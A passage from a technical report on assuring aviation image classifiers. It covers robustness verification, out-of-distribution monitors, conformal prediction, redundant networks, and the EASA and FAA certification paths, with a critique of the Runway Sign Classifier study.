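Brightness is the easiest case. The verifier can treat b, the amount added to every pixel, as the network's only input. In the two-pixel example, x₁ − x₂ does not depend on b, so A − B = 0.5 + 2b. The answer remains A if the picture brightens by any amount or darkens by less than 0.25. When the pixels could change independently, the proof covered only changes of up to 0.25 in either direction.

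A verifier can also handle blur of a fixed shape. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so pixel values change linearly as the sharp picture gradually blends into the blurred one. They don't change linearly as the blur widens, so the verifier has to divide the widths into short ranges and bound every pixel within each range.

Rotation is harder because pixels at sharp edges change quickly. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel image by 0.36 degrees moves its corners by one pixel. A pixel there can change from black to white during that rotation, and bounds that allow every such pixel to take any value are too loose for a proof.

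The MetaRoom problems use a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate the range of values each pixel can take as the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues describe movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Covering one degree of rotation in steps that extend 0.00025 degrees either way would take 2,000 proofs per image. The pixel ranges also allow combinations that no camera position would produce, and some of the six counterexamples may be such combinations.

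Smoothing can also use physical parameters, such as rotation angle. If users rotate the image by random angles with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 99% of the copies get the same class, the formula gives a radius of 4.65 degrees. This assumes that two successive rotations have the same effect as one rotation by the sum of their angles. That is only approximately true for real pixels, because each rotation interpolates between pixels and loses the corners, so a valid proof must also bound the resulting error.

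When no formula describes a change to an image, developers can train a second network to generate the changed images and verify the two networks together. One VNN-COMP set applies this method to handwritten digits that lean sideways, and alpha-beta-CROWN found 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. Another set covers a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network takes as inputs the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and several tools solved all 60 problems. Proofs about the controller apply to real taxiways only as far as the generated images match real ones, which engineers still have to test.

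### Estimating robustness with gRoMA and DEM

Aviation authorities accept failures that are rare enough, so some researchers estimate how often small changes alter the answer rather than prove that they never do. Levy and colleagues developed one such method, gRoMA, before DEM. For each class, it estimates the probability that two images at most ε apart get scores for that class that differ by less than a chosen amount. Separate estimates matter because robustness can vary greatly between classes.

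DEM applies a related idea to each answer while the classifier is in use:

1. The classifier assigns a class to the image.
2. DEM makes a set number of random copies within ε of the image and classifies them.
3. It counts how many copies get the same class as the original.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, it accepts the answer. Otherwise it flags the image for a person to check.

To set ε and the threshold, developers collect images that the network classifies correctly and create adversarial versions with known attacks. They try every combination of the two values and keep the one that best separates the original images from the adversarial ones, with different thresholds for different classes. Katz and colleagues tested DEM on two common types of network and report that it detected adversarial inputs better than earlier methods. For some classes, they consider its success rate high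 enough for aerospace requirements, and they hope it can eventually support systems at level A.

The evidence does not yet justify that hope. By the rule of three, it takes about three billion random copies of a single image to show that the probability of a copy changing class is below 10⁻⁹, the figure for catastrophic failures. More importantly, DEM, like metamorphic testing, accepts errors that the classifier repeats consistently, such as misreading a foggy sign in almost every random copy.

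DEM has the advantage of needing no access to the network's weights. Two of the VNN-COMP tools, NNV and n2v, also offer statistical guarantees for networks too large for their proof methods.

### What a proof leaves open

A local proof covers only images whose pixel values are close to those of one image. If the aircraft moves and the edge of the sign shifts by a pixel, some pixels change from red to grey. This change is far larger than the two grey levels the proof allows, so the proof does not cover the new image. Certified accuracy is an average measured on a test set, so distribution shift can make it misleading, just as it can with ordinary accuracy.

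A proof that the answer cannot change does not show that the answer is right. If the classifier wrongly classifies a picture of a person on the taxiway as "negative", a verifier may prove that it gives the same answer for every nearby picture. Evaluators can check the answer against a label during testing, but they have no labels once the classifier is in use. With a larger ε, the set may also include pictures whose correct class is different, for which the answer should change.

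The classifier in the aircraft may also calculate slightly different scores from the one in the proof. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore disagree on a close decision. The scores differ more if developers round the weights to 8 bits to fit the network on a small processor. They must then verify the rounded network or prove a limit on the effect of rounding.

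This problem affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so the judges could count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, but Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. One tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

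Verifiers can also contain faults. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Agate received 955, many of them because of a bug in its output, while alpha-beta-CROWN received one. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months mostly with an AI coding tool, came second with no penalties.

A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. ACT had received ten penalties on other problems, and the designers of this set had removed most images with known counterexamples. Nobody can tell from the score whether ACT's proofs are valid. In the long term, the organisers want to make tools output their proofs so that others can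 check them.

### The case for formal methods in aviation

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents a joint study with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how formal methods could support learning assurance. The study dealt with EASA's objectives for the stability of the learning algorithm and the trained model. EASA writes on its MLEAP project page that the study identified formal methods as "efficient means to meet certification objectives". Collins Aerospace (2023) describes formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance, meaning a method applicants could use to show that they meet the rules.

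The study's practical example was a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings. Collins also contributed this problem to VNN-COMP, with three kinds of property. The first two are local. Small changes to a reading should not change the estimate much, and a change in a given direction should move the estimate in the correct direction. The third requires the estimate to stay within expected limits over whole ranges of inputs. Several tools solved all 62 cases, but the networks have at most 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs. Proofs for image classifiers remain almost entirely local, because nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a holding-position sign.

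Local proofs are still useful for faults that engineers can describe exactly, such as a dead pixel in the camera. A verifier could check each of the 50,176 positions in a greyscale picture, allowing the pixel there to take any value. Each check is a small problem because only one input changes. Testers could try all 256 values for one pixel, but two dead pixels give more than 80 trillion combinations of positions and values, and only a proof could cover them all.

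When a proof fails because the verifier finds a counterexample, developers can examine that image and look for similar weaknesses in the training data. They can also rank the test images by certified radius. If the road signs with the smallest radii are mostly wet or seen from the side, testers know to collect more real images taken in those conditions.

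## Detecting and refusing images outside the tested conditions

Test results and proofs apply only to images like those the engineers tested. In use, the sign reader may also receive images of fog thicker than its ODD allows, a sign in an unfamiliar style or a deer, and it would still label each image with one of its classes. Engineers therefore add a monitor that accepts or refuses each label. If the monitor refuses a label, a fallback such as the pilot or a conventional system takes over.

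### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor compares measured conditions with the ODD. If the ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres and the airport's instruments measure 150, the system switches the sign reader off. It can check speed and light level the same way. Cima and colleagues add measurements of the image itself, including brightness, contrast and entropy, which indicates how much texture the image contains. Engineers can calculate these for parts of the image as well as the whole, because low sun can overexpose one corner while the average brightness stays normal. Correcting an image does not bring it back inside the ODD, because a dark picture that software has brightened will pass a brightness check but may contain less information than one taken in good light.

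Engineers can verify such a check like ordinary software, since it compares a few numbers with fixed limits. It will not detect a deer in clear daylight, or the rare European sign that is inside the ODD but the model never learned. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is meant to catch these by measuring how unusual an image is compared with the training images. Slow drift is a separate problem because it shows only in statistics over many images.

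A confidence threshold refuses images when the classifier's choice between its classes is unclear, so it does not reliably detect images unlike the training data. It may refuse an ambiguous image of a sign half covered in dirt, even if the image resembles many training images, and accept an image of a deer that the network confidently classifies as a person.

An OOD detector can also refuse images that the classifier would get right. A person in heavy rain may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to recognise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the standard benchmark for OOD detectors, therefore includes a "full-spectrum" setting, which tests whether a detector flags new classes while still accepting known classes in changed conditions.

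### Two scores for unfamiliar images

Let z_k be the raw score from the classifier's last layer for class k. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j)

The oldest OOD score is 1 minus the largest p_k. Suppose the taxiway classifier gives a picture raw scores of 4 for aircraft, 1 for vehicle, 0 for person and 0 for "negative". The largest p_k is 0.92, so the OOD score is 0.08 and the picture counts as familiar. A second picture with raw scores of 14, 11, 10 and 10 gets the same OOD score, because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. The energy score is −log(sum of e^(z_j)), which also depends on their overall size. It is −4.1 for the first picture and −14.1 for the second, where a lower value means more familiar.

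Other detectors use the layer before the last, which converts each image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, describe a current version, Mahalanobis++. It scales the feature vector f to length 1 and measures its distance from the average training vector m_c of each class:

d_c = (f − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − m_c)

The OOD score is the smallest d_c. The matrix S describes how much the features vary within a class, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where training images hardly vary. A deviation of 0.2 adds 4 to the distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.1, and 100 if it is 0.02.

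Both scores depend on the network they are supposed to check. If the network was trained to ignore antlers and the number of legs, the distance between the deer's feature vector and those of people may be small.

### Results on near and far test sets

Researchers report two figures for OOD detectors, AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR@95). AUROC is the same quantity as the AUC in the X-ray studies. Here it is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. To calculate FPR@95, testers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of OOD images it accepts. Familiar images are the positives, so an accepted OOD image is a false positive.

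Far-OOD sets contain images very different from the training classes, while near-OOD sets contain images of closely related classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large classifier that is 91.5% accurate on relabelled ImageNet images. The table gives the best detector's result on each set.

| OOD test set | Type | AUROC | OOD images accepted (FPR@95) |
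|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | Far | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures | Far | 94.1% | 21.2% |
| NINCO | Near | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 84.2% | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of ImageNet's classes. One is a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The set is necessarily hard because people had already mistaken these images for ImageNet classes, but it resembles a case that worries safety engineers, an unfamiliar object that looks like a familiar one. The AUROC of 84.2% on this set makes detection look better than it would be in use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would refuse far too many familiar images.

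The figures for the easier sets are biased in both directions. Several of these sets contain some images that do belong to ImageNet classes, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong, which understates its performance. But the researchers also picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results. This overstates the performance a developer can expect, because a developer has to choose one detector in advance and none was best on every set.

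The best detection method also depends on the network. For ResNet-50 on far-OOD images, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an FPR@95 of 51.5% for softmax, 38.4% for energy and 62.9% for the original Mahalanobis distance. Far-OOD images are not always easier to detect than near-OOD ones. *AOE* (2026) reports that, for classifiers of the small CIFAR-100 photographs, the softmax score accepts 54.8% of near-OOD images and 58.7% of far-OOD images.

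With models trained on both images and text, developers can also supply names of things outside the classes and refuse any image that matches one of these names better than it matches any class name. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked a language model for 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, and the best image-text model then accepted 51.3% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. When they supplied the true names of the objects, it accepted only 6.0%, so it could distinguish most of the objects once someone had named them. For a taxiway, developers would think to list deer and baggage carts, but the list would omit any object they had not anticipated.

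### When unfamiliar images are rare

A monitor with an FPR@95 of 20% refuses 80% of OOD images and wrongly refuses 5% of in-distribution images. If 1 image in 1,000 is OOD, then in a set of 100,000 images the monitor refuses 80 of the 100 OOD images and 4,995 of the 99,900 in-distribution images. Only 80 of its 5,075 refusals, about 1.6%, are correct.

If the aircraft passes 42 signs per hour, as in the earlier example, and the monitor checks each sign once, the crew gets about two needless refusals per hour. For half the refusals to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor could wrongly refuse only 0.08% of familiar images. With a threshold that refused so few familiar images, the monitor would catch far fewer OOD images.

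The low share of correct refusals matters less if a refusal causes little disruption. A hospital might accept sending an extra 5% of scans to a radiologist, but no airline would accept an aircraft that brakes unnecessarily twice an hour.

OOD images that the monitor accepts also count against the acceptance criterion. If 1 in 1,000 holding-position signs is OOD, the monitor accepts 20% of those, and the classifier misses every accepted sign, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter, or 40% of the sign reader's allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁴. At the 65% acceptance rate measured on Fi-ImageNet-1k, misses on these signs alone would exceed the allowance.

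### Calibrated confidence and selective classification

A confidence threshold is easier to set if the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often its answers are right. Cima and colleagues cite research from 2005 that found neural networks well calibrated, and later work that found larger networks trained with newer methods were not. Modern networks are usually overconfident. Developers can correct this by dividing all raw scores by a constant fitted on separate labelled images. Dividing the taxiway classifier's scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0 by 2 reduces its top probability from 92% to 67% without changing the answer. The correction holds only for images like those used to fit it, so a calibrated classifier can still be overconfident when shown something different, such as a deer.

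In selective classification, the system classifies an image only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of images it classifies, and selective risk is the error rate on those images.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which was wrong on 7.1% of the 10,000 test images. The study compared five scores: the softmax score, the entropy of the probabilities (−Σ p_k ln p_k), the distance from the average features of the predicted class, and two combinations of these. It set thresholds in three steps:

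1. Fix 21 candidate thresholds for each score before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted images and errors in a calibration set and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate. The Bonferroni correction covers 315 combinations: five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set.
3. Among the thresholds whose upper limit is below the target, choose the one that accepts the most images.

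With a target error rate of 5%, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images. The classifier got 15 of these wrong, which put the upper limit on the error rate for accepted images at 4.0%. The threshold accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the classifier got 2.05% of those wrong.

Adding the feature distance made the results worse. The combination of all three signals accepted only 80.6% of the test images at the same target, and with 250 calibration images it could not meet the target at any threshold. The 5,000 test images that entropy ranked as most trusted included 8 errors, compared with 34 for the three-signal combination. The study used a simple distance that ignores how features vary together, so better distances such as Mahalanobis++ might still help.

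*ShiftGuard* includes no test under distribution shift. Its guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the images in use come from the same source, and its results come from one network, one dataset and one training run. The remaining error rate, eight in 5,000 or 0.16%, is also too high for strict criteria, at more than three times the sign reader's allowance. To certify that allowance with the same correction for 315 combinations, developers would need about 17,500 accepted calibration images without an error.

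### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes instead of refusing to answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose developers have 999 labelled calibration images that they did not use for training, and want the set to contain the correct class 95% of the time.

1. For each calibration image, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
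2. They sort these 999 values and call the 950th smallest q.
3. For a new image, the system reports every class for which 1 minus the probability is at most q.

The proof uses the new image's value for its correct class, which is unknown. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, this value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 values. Its rank is therefore 950 or less with probability 95% (slightly more if there are ties), and the reported set includes the correct class exactly when this happens. In general, with n calibration images and a permitted error α, q is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

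The proof holds for any network, even a bad one, which produces large sets. A monitor can accept sets with one class and refuse the others, but the 95% guarantee applies to all images together, not to the accepted ones alone. If 60% of the sets contain a single class and all the errors (5% of images) fall among them, 8.3% of the accepted answers are wrong.

The guarantee no longer holds when the images come from a different source. Suppose 3% of the calibration images show fog, and the sets contain the correct class for 40% of the foggy images and 96.7% of the others. The average is 95%, the guaranteed rate. At an airport where 30% of the images show fog, the average falls to 80%. The guarantee is meaningless for the deer, since no class in the list is correct.

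### Redundant networks and shared errors

Another way to catch errors is to run two networks and act if either reports a holding-position sign. If each misses a sign with probability p and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss it with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

For p = 1% and independent misses, the chance that both networks miss is 1 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 1 in 200, so the second network only halves the miss rate. To stay within the sign reader's allowance, the correlation must be at most 0.04.

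Evaluators need labelled encounters to count how often both networks miss the same holding-position sign, because comparing the networks' answers in use does not reveal shared misses. The networks disagree on about 2% of signs if their misses are independent but only about 1% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, so the more dangerous pair looks more reliable.

The classic evidence against assuming independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), a study of ordinary software in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program from one specification. In a million tests, two or more versions failed together 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were difficult for several of the programmers.

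Neural networks often have more in common than those programs, including training images, labels and design. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared which images convolutional networks and people got wrong. Different networks made very similar errors, while the errors of networks and people overlapped little more than expected by chance. This suggests that a person is a better check on a network than a second network is, at least when the person has time to look.

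Newer models still have this problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers that differed in design and training, and each accepted at least 64% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, even with the detector that worked best for it. The best two accepted 64.4% and 65.0%, so they must have accepted at least 29% of the images in common.

ECSS, the body that writes standards for European space projects, gives this guidance in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024): "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It prefers conventional software or hardware as a check. This is sound advice for a backup that has to do the classifier's job, such as the satellite receiver with an airport map, but it cannot apply to every monitor, because no conventional algorithm can recognise an arbitrary unfamiliar object. The sign system described earlier uses a second network as a monitor, and the handbook's own list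 of tools includes a check of whether incoming data resemble the training data.

### Verifying the monitor

A monitor needs its own acceptance criteria and tests. Cima and colleagues treat the OOD detector as a safety component that needs the same kind of statistical analysis as the classifier. They want developers to estimate the probability that the detector misses an OOD image, and they argue that the network, the tracking software and the detector together need a high assurance level.

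The main difficulty is that developers have to choose the unfamiliar images on which they test the detector. They often tune it on part of an out-of-distribution collection and test it on the rest, which shows only that it can recognise that collection. Lee and Kang measured the effect of this practice by tuning a simple linear detector that used all the network's features, and also testing it on collections it had never seen.

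| Classifier trained on | AUROC on the collection used for tuning | AUROC on an unseen collection | AUROC of a score with no tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (average of 11 networks) | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 (average of 6 designs) | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

On CIFAR-100, tuning made the detector worse at recognising anything new. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not have this effect on either benchmark. Developers of the taxiway monitor should therefore hold out whole kinds of object for testing. For example, they could tune on deer and baggage carts, then test on drones and fallen cargo.

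If a monitor catches one kind of object in all of 59 independent encounters, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of objects of that kind. The claim does not extend to other kinds, and nobody knows how often each kind will appear. The estimate of how many out-of-distribution images get past the monitor is therefore much less well supported than the miss rate measured inside the operational design domain.

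False refusals are easier to measure because they occur on familiar images, which developers have plenty of. Developers should count these refusals separately for each condition. A monitor that refuses 5% of images overall may refuse 3.5% in clear weather and half in fog, which would make the sign reader nearly useless in the weather when crews most need it.

### Making the fallback safe

A refusal prevents harm only if the fallback handles the refused case correctly. Suppose the monitor refuses 5% of holding-position signs and the fallback misses 1% of those. The fallback then contributes 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ misses per encounter, which is the sign reader's entire allowance and leaves no room for the classifier's own errors. The 1% must be measured on refused images, which are often the hardest. A pilot who reads 99.9% of signs in clear weather may miss many more in the fog that caused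 the refusal.

The ECSS handbook describes a safety cage, a set of rules that block or replace a network's output before it can lead to an accident. Its example is a Moon lander whose network estimates the height above the surface to decide when to fire the engine. Firing too early wastes fuel, and firing too late destroys the lander. A conventional algorithm also estimates the height. If the two estimates disagree, fixed rules determine which one the lander uses, and near the surface they favour the conventional algorithm because it is more predictable, though less precise.

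Switching from one to the other can itself be dangerous. According to the handbook, the system may pass through unsafe states on its way to a safe one. If the two height estimates differ by 20 metres, for instance, an abrupt switch could make the lander change its thrust suddenly just above the ground. Cima and colleagues object to adding monitors freely for a similar reason. The interaction between monitor, switch and fallback can make the whole system harder to analyse and can even reduce its safety. Engineers therefore have to test the switch in the complete system, by forcing refusals at the worst moments.

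Cima and colleagues also describe an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline. Its monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show it too far to one side, if the network's estimate of the centreline differs from that of a conventional vision algorithm, or if an OOD detector flags the image as unfamiliar. The designers do not rely on the OOD detector for safety. If it misses an unfamiliar image, the navigation check can still stop the aircraft before it leaves the pavement.

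The fallback also needs time to act. If the sign reader works only at distances up to 20 metres, a refusal based on the image of the sign comes too late for a pilot to take over and stop. A check of measured visibility can warn the crew before the aircraft starts to taxi.

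## How aviation, medicine, road vehicles and defence approve classifiers

Of the four fields, aviation has the most detailed guidance for learned components, but its authorities have approved very few. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images.

### EASA's W-shaped process

Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system and then for its software. Going up the right side, they test each level against its requirements. EASA adds a second dip for the learning, which turns the V into a W:

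1. Engineers derive requirements for the learned component and for its data from the requirements for the whole system.
2. They collect, label and check the data.
3. They choose the type of model, the loss and the training settings, and write down the metrics and the acceptable level for each.
4. They train the model and measure it on the held-out test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the frozen model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that it still behaves the same way.
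6. They build it into the system and verify each level against the requirements from step 1.

Step 5 needs its own checks because developers often shrink a network to fit a small processor, for example by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. EASA allows changes at this stage only if they don't affect the model's behaviour or performance. Developers must make any other change in the learning stage, so that the tests in step 4 cover it.

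EASA numbers its objectives, and these are the main ones for the model itself:

| Objective | What the applicant has to provide |
|---|---|
| LM-02 | Metrics for performance, stability and robustness, with acceptable levels |
| LM-04, LM-14 | A generalisation bound, and a check of it on the test set |
| LM-07 | Evidence that training is reproducible and the model is neither too simple nor too flexible |
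| LM-09 | Performance on the test set, for use in the safety assessment |
| LM-11 | The effect on the model of changed training images, wrong labels or new starting weights |
| LM-12 | The effect of ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Behaviour in adverse conditions such as snow, and on out-of-distribution and adversarial images |
| IMP-04 | The effect of converting the model for the aircraft's computer |

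LM-11 addresses the problem of tied models from the Camelyon17 experiments. Applicants can retrain with several random seeds to check whether the training procedure produces the same behaviour each time, but they can check this only on the images they have.

A related objective, LM-08, is less useful for a classifier. EASA has applicants measure the chosen model's "bias" as the mean of its errors on the training images and its "variance" as the statistical variance of those errors. If each answer counts as 0 when right and 1 when wrong, the variance adds no information, because a mean error of e always gives a variance of e × (1 − e). Every network with a 2% error rate, for example, has a variance of 0.0196. Statisticians normally use "variance" to mean how much a model changes when developers train it on different data, which LM-11 covers better.

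### Who sets the acceptable levels

EASA gives no figures for robustness or stability. Applicants define and document the acceptable levels, which EASA says "generally depend on the use case". This is reasonable because a fixed tolerance for fog would be too strict for a system that switches itself off in fog and too lax for one that has no backup.

The drawback is that two applicants with similar systems can commit to different levels. The safety assessment limits the miss rate but doesn't settle how much blur or noise to test with. EASA asks only that the disturbances in the stability tests be representative of the ODD.

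The applicant also writes the ODD, and EASA lets its ranges be narrower than those of the system's whole operational domain, so that the model only has to work where it performs well enough. The sign reader's developers could therefore remove fog from the ODD after a poor result. But the aircraft would still taxi in fog, so something else would have to read the signs then, and the engineers would need to show that it does so reliably.

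### The state of the European rules

EASA can use the concept paper as guidance in individual projects, but says it is not yet definitive. The formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses.

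The NPA is deliberately general. EASA will apply it to individual areas of aviation in a second proposal. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) expected that proposal in 2026. It had not yet appeared when AVweb reported on the first.

The proposed third issue of the concept paper (June 2026) extends the guidance to what EASA calls advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved at all. It also adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. These additions are of little use to an applicant with an ordinary frozen classifier.

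Until the rules exist, applicants negotiate project by project. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA uses special conditions and certification review items for these negotiations, based on the objectives in its concept paper. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) works similarly. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on the first issue of EASA's paper, which covered only AI that assists people.

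### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began with individual applications rather than general rules. An applicant describes its system and agrees with the FAA, in an "issue paper", on how to show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot always makes the decision, and submitted the network's design, ODD, training data and test results. The FAA approved the issue paper.

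Cofer works for Collins, so this account comes partly from the applicant. The case is also of limited help to developers of image classifiers. A network that replaces an existing altitude calculation can be compared with that calculation on any input, but a classifier that recognises holding-position signs has no existing formula to be compared with.

American and European authorities usually recognise each other's approvals more easily when both accept the same industry standard, as they do with DO-178C. Two aviation standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue will cover only frozen models trained on labelled data, at level C or below, and will leave out information security and human factors.

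The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

EASA's main worry about the standard is that it will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA objects to its content. It thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build the model and too little on the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants applicants to specify and demonstrate instead:

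- how closely the outputs match the correct ones
- how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- its sensitivity to small changes of input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

The FAA has a point, because a developer can follow every step of a process and still produce a network that misses signs in fog. But tests of the finished model depend on facts about how it was developed. Evaluators who receive only a frozen network and a test score need the developer's records to check whether the test images also appeared in the training set.

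A first approval is taking longer than the industry expected. Daedalean has been working with both authorities on a camera system that detects other aircraft, with versions for aeroplanes and helicopters, both at level C. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reported that the authorities had finished two of four audits and that certification was likely by the end of 2025. In October 2025, AOPA still described the aeroplane version as undergoing certification. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first European approval to go to a system that warns crews of a runway overrun, followed by one that detects traffic.

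When EASA (2026) described its guidance and rulemaking to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it did not name an approved product. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

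### A level C case worked through: the Runway Sign Classifier

Researchers have also tried to meet the existing standard, DO-178C, without waiting for a new one. *Runway Sign Classifier*, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, is the most complete public attempt for an image classifier. It considers three versions of the system. A version that only shows signs to the pilot needs level D, the version described earlier, which can warn the crew or brake, needs level C, and a version that steers the aircraft by itself would need level B or A. The paper deals with the level C version.

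Two networks look at every camera image. Each draws a box around any sign it finds and assigns the sign a class.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, finds and classifies signs in one pass | Faster R-CNN, proposes locations and then classifies them |
| Image-processing layers | 19 | 50 |
| Programming environment | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear flight simulator | X-Plane flight simulator |

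Different people developed the two networks. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware, but the researchers tested the networks only as models, not on aircraft computers.

A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and passes on the first network's output if both report the same class and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical boxes.

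The developers set the IoU threshold at 0.32. Two boxes of the same size reach that value when one is shifted sideways by about half its width. Airport signs often stand side by side, so with a threshold this loose, the networks could be detecting different neighbouring panels. The monitor would still catch the error if the panels belonged to different classes.

The developers measured the overlap between the two networks' boxes on the FlightGear test images and chose a threshold that would let the system give a valid output more than 95% of the time. They did not report how many wrong outputs get past the monitor at a threshold of 0.32 or any other value, which a safety assessment needs to know. Because they tuned the threshold on the test set, those images can no longer provide an independent test of the system.

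The reported statistics contain an error as well. The developers fitted a Beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 5.88 and 3.01. They give its mean as 0.66, which is correct, and its standard deviation as 0.54, which is impossible. No quantity confined between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a standard deviation above 0.47. The stated parameters give

√[5.88 × 3.01 ÷ (8.89² × 9.89)] = 0.15

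With this value, about 2% of overlaps fall below 0.32, so the threshold more than meets the availability target. On the same curve, a stricter threshold of 0.39 would have kept 95% of outputs.

If only one network detects a holding-position sign, the monitor marks the output as invalid, and the crew can learn that the sign reader is not working. It is more dangerous if both networks miss the sign, because the monitor then has no boxes to compare and the crew gets no warning. Such misses are rare only if the networks' errors are nearly independent, and the developers did not measure how often both networks missed the same sign.

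**Compliance with DO-178C.** The developers examined 23 objectives that apply at level C but not at level D. They report that they met 14 directly, covered four by tests on the model and justified five through the two-network architecture. Their own list of objectives supports only four in the last group:

| Outcome | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 | Reviews of the data requirements, tests of the networks |
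| Tested on the model, not on the code in the aircraft | 4 | Code complies with the low-level requirements and is robust |
| Justified by the architecture | 4 | Tracing to requirements, test coverage of low-level requirements and of code |
| Left out of the study | 1 | Coverage of the connections between parts of the software |

In ordinary software, engineers use the four objectives in the third group to find unintended behaviour. The developers could not meet these objectives for a neural network, so the monitor has to catch such behaviour instead. It can do so only if the two networks rarely make the same mistake. The different designs and simulators help, but both networks were trained on artificial images generated from the same list of airports, weather conditions and distances. If both simulators draw wet signs without glare, for example, both networks may fail on real wet signs.

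The assurance levels depend on the same assumption. The developers assign level D to each network and claim level C for the pair. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not accept a lower level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. An applicant would have to persuade the agency that adding a second learned component justifies one.

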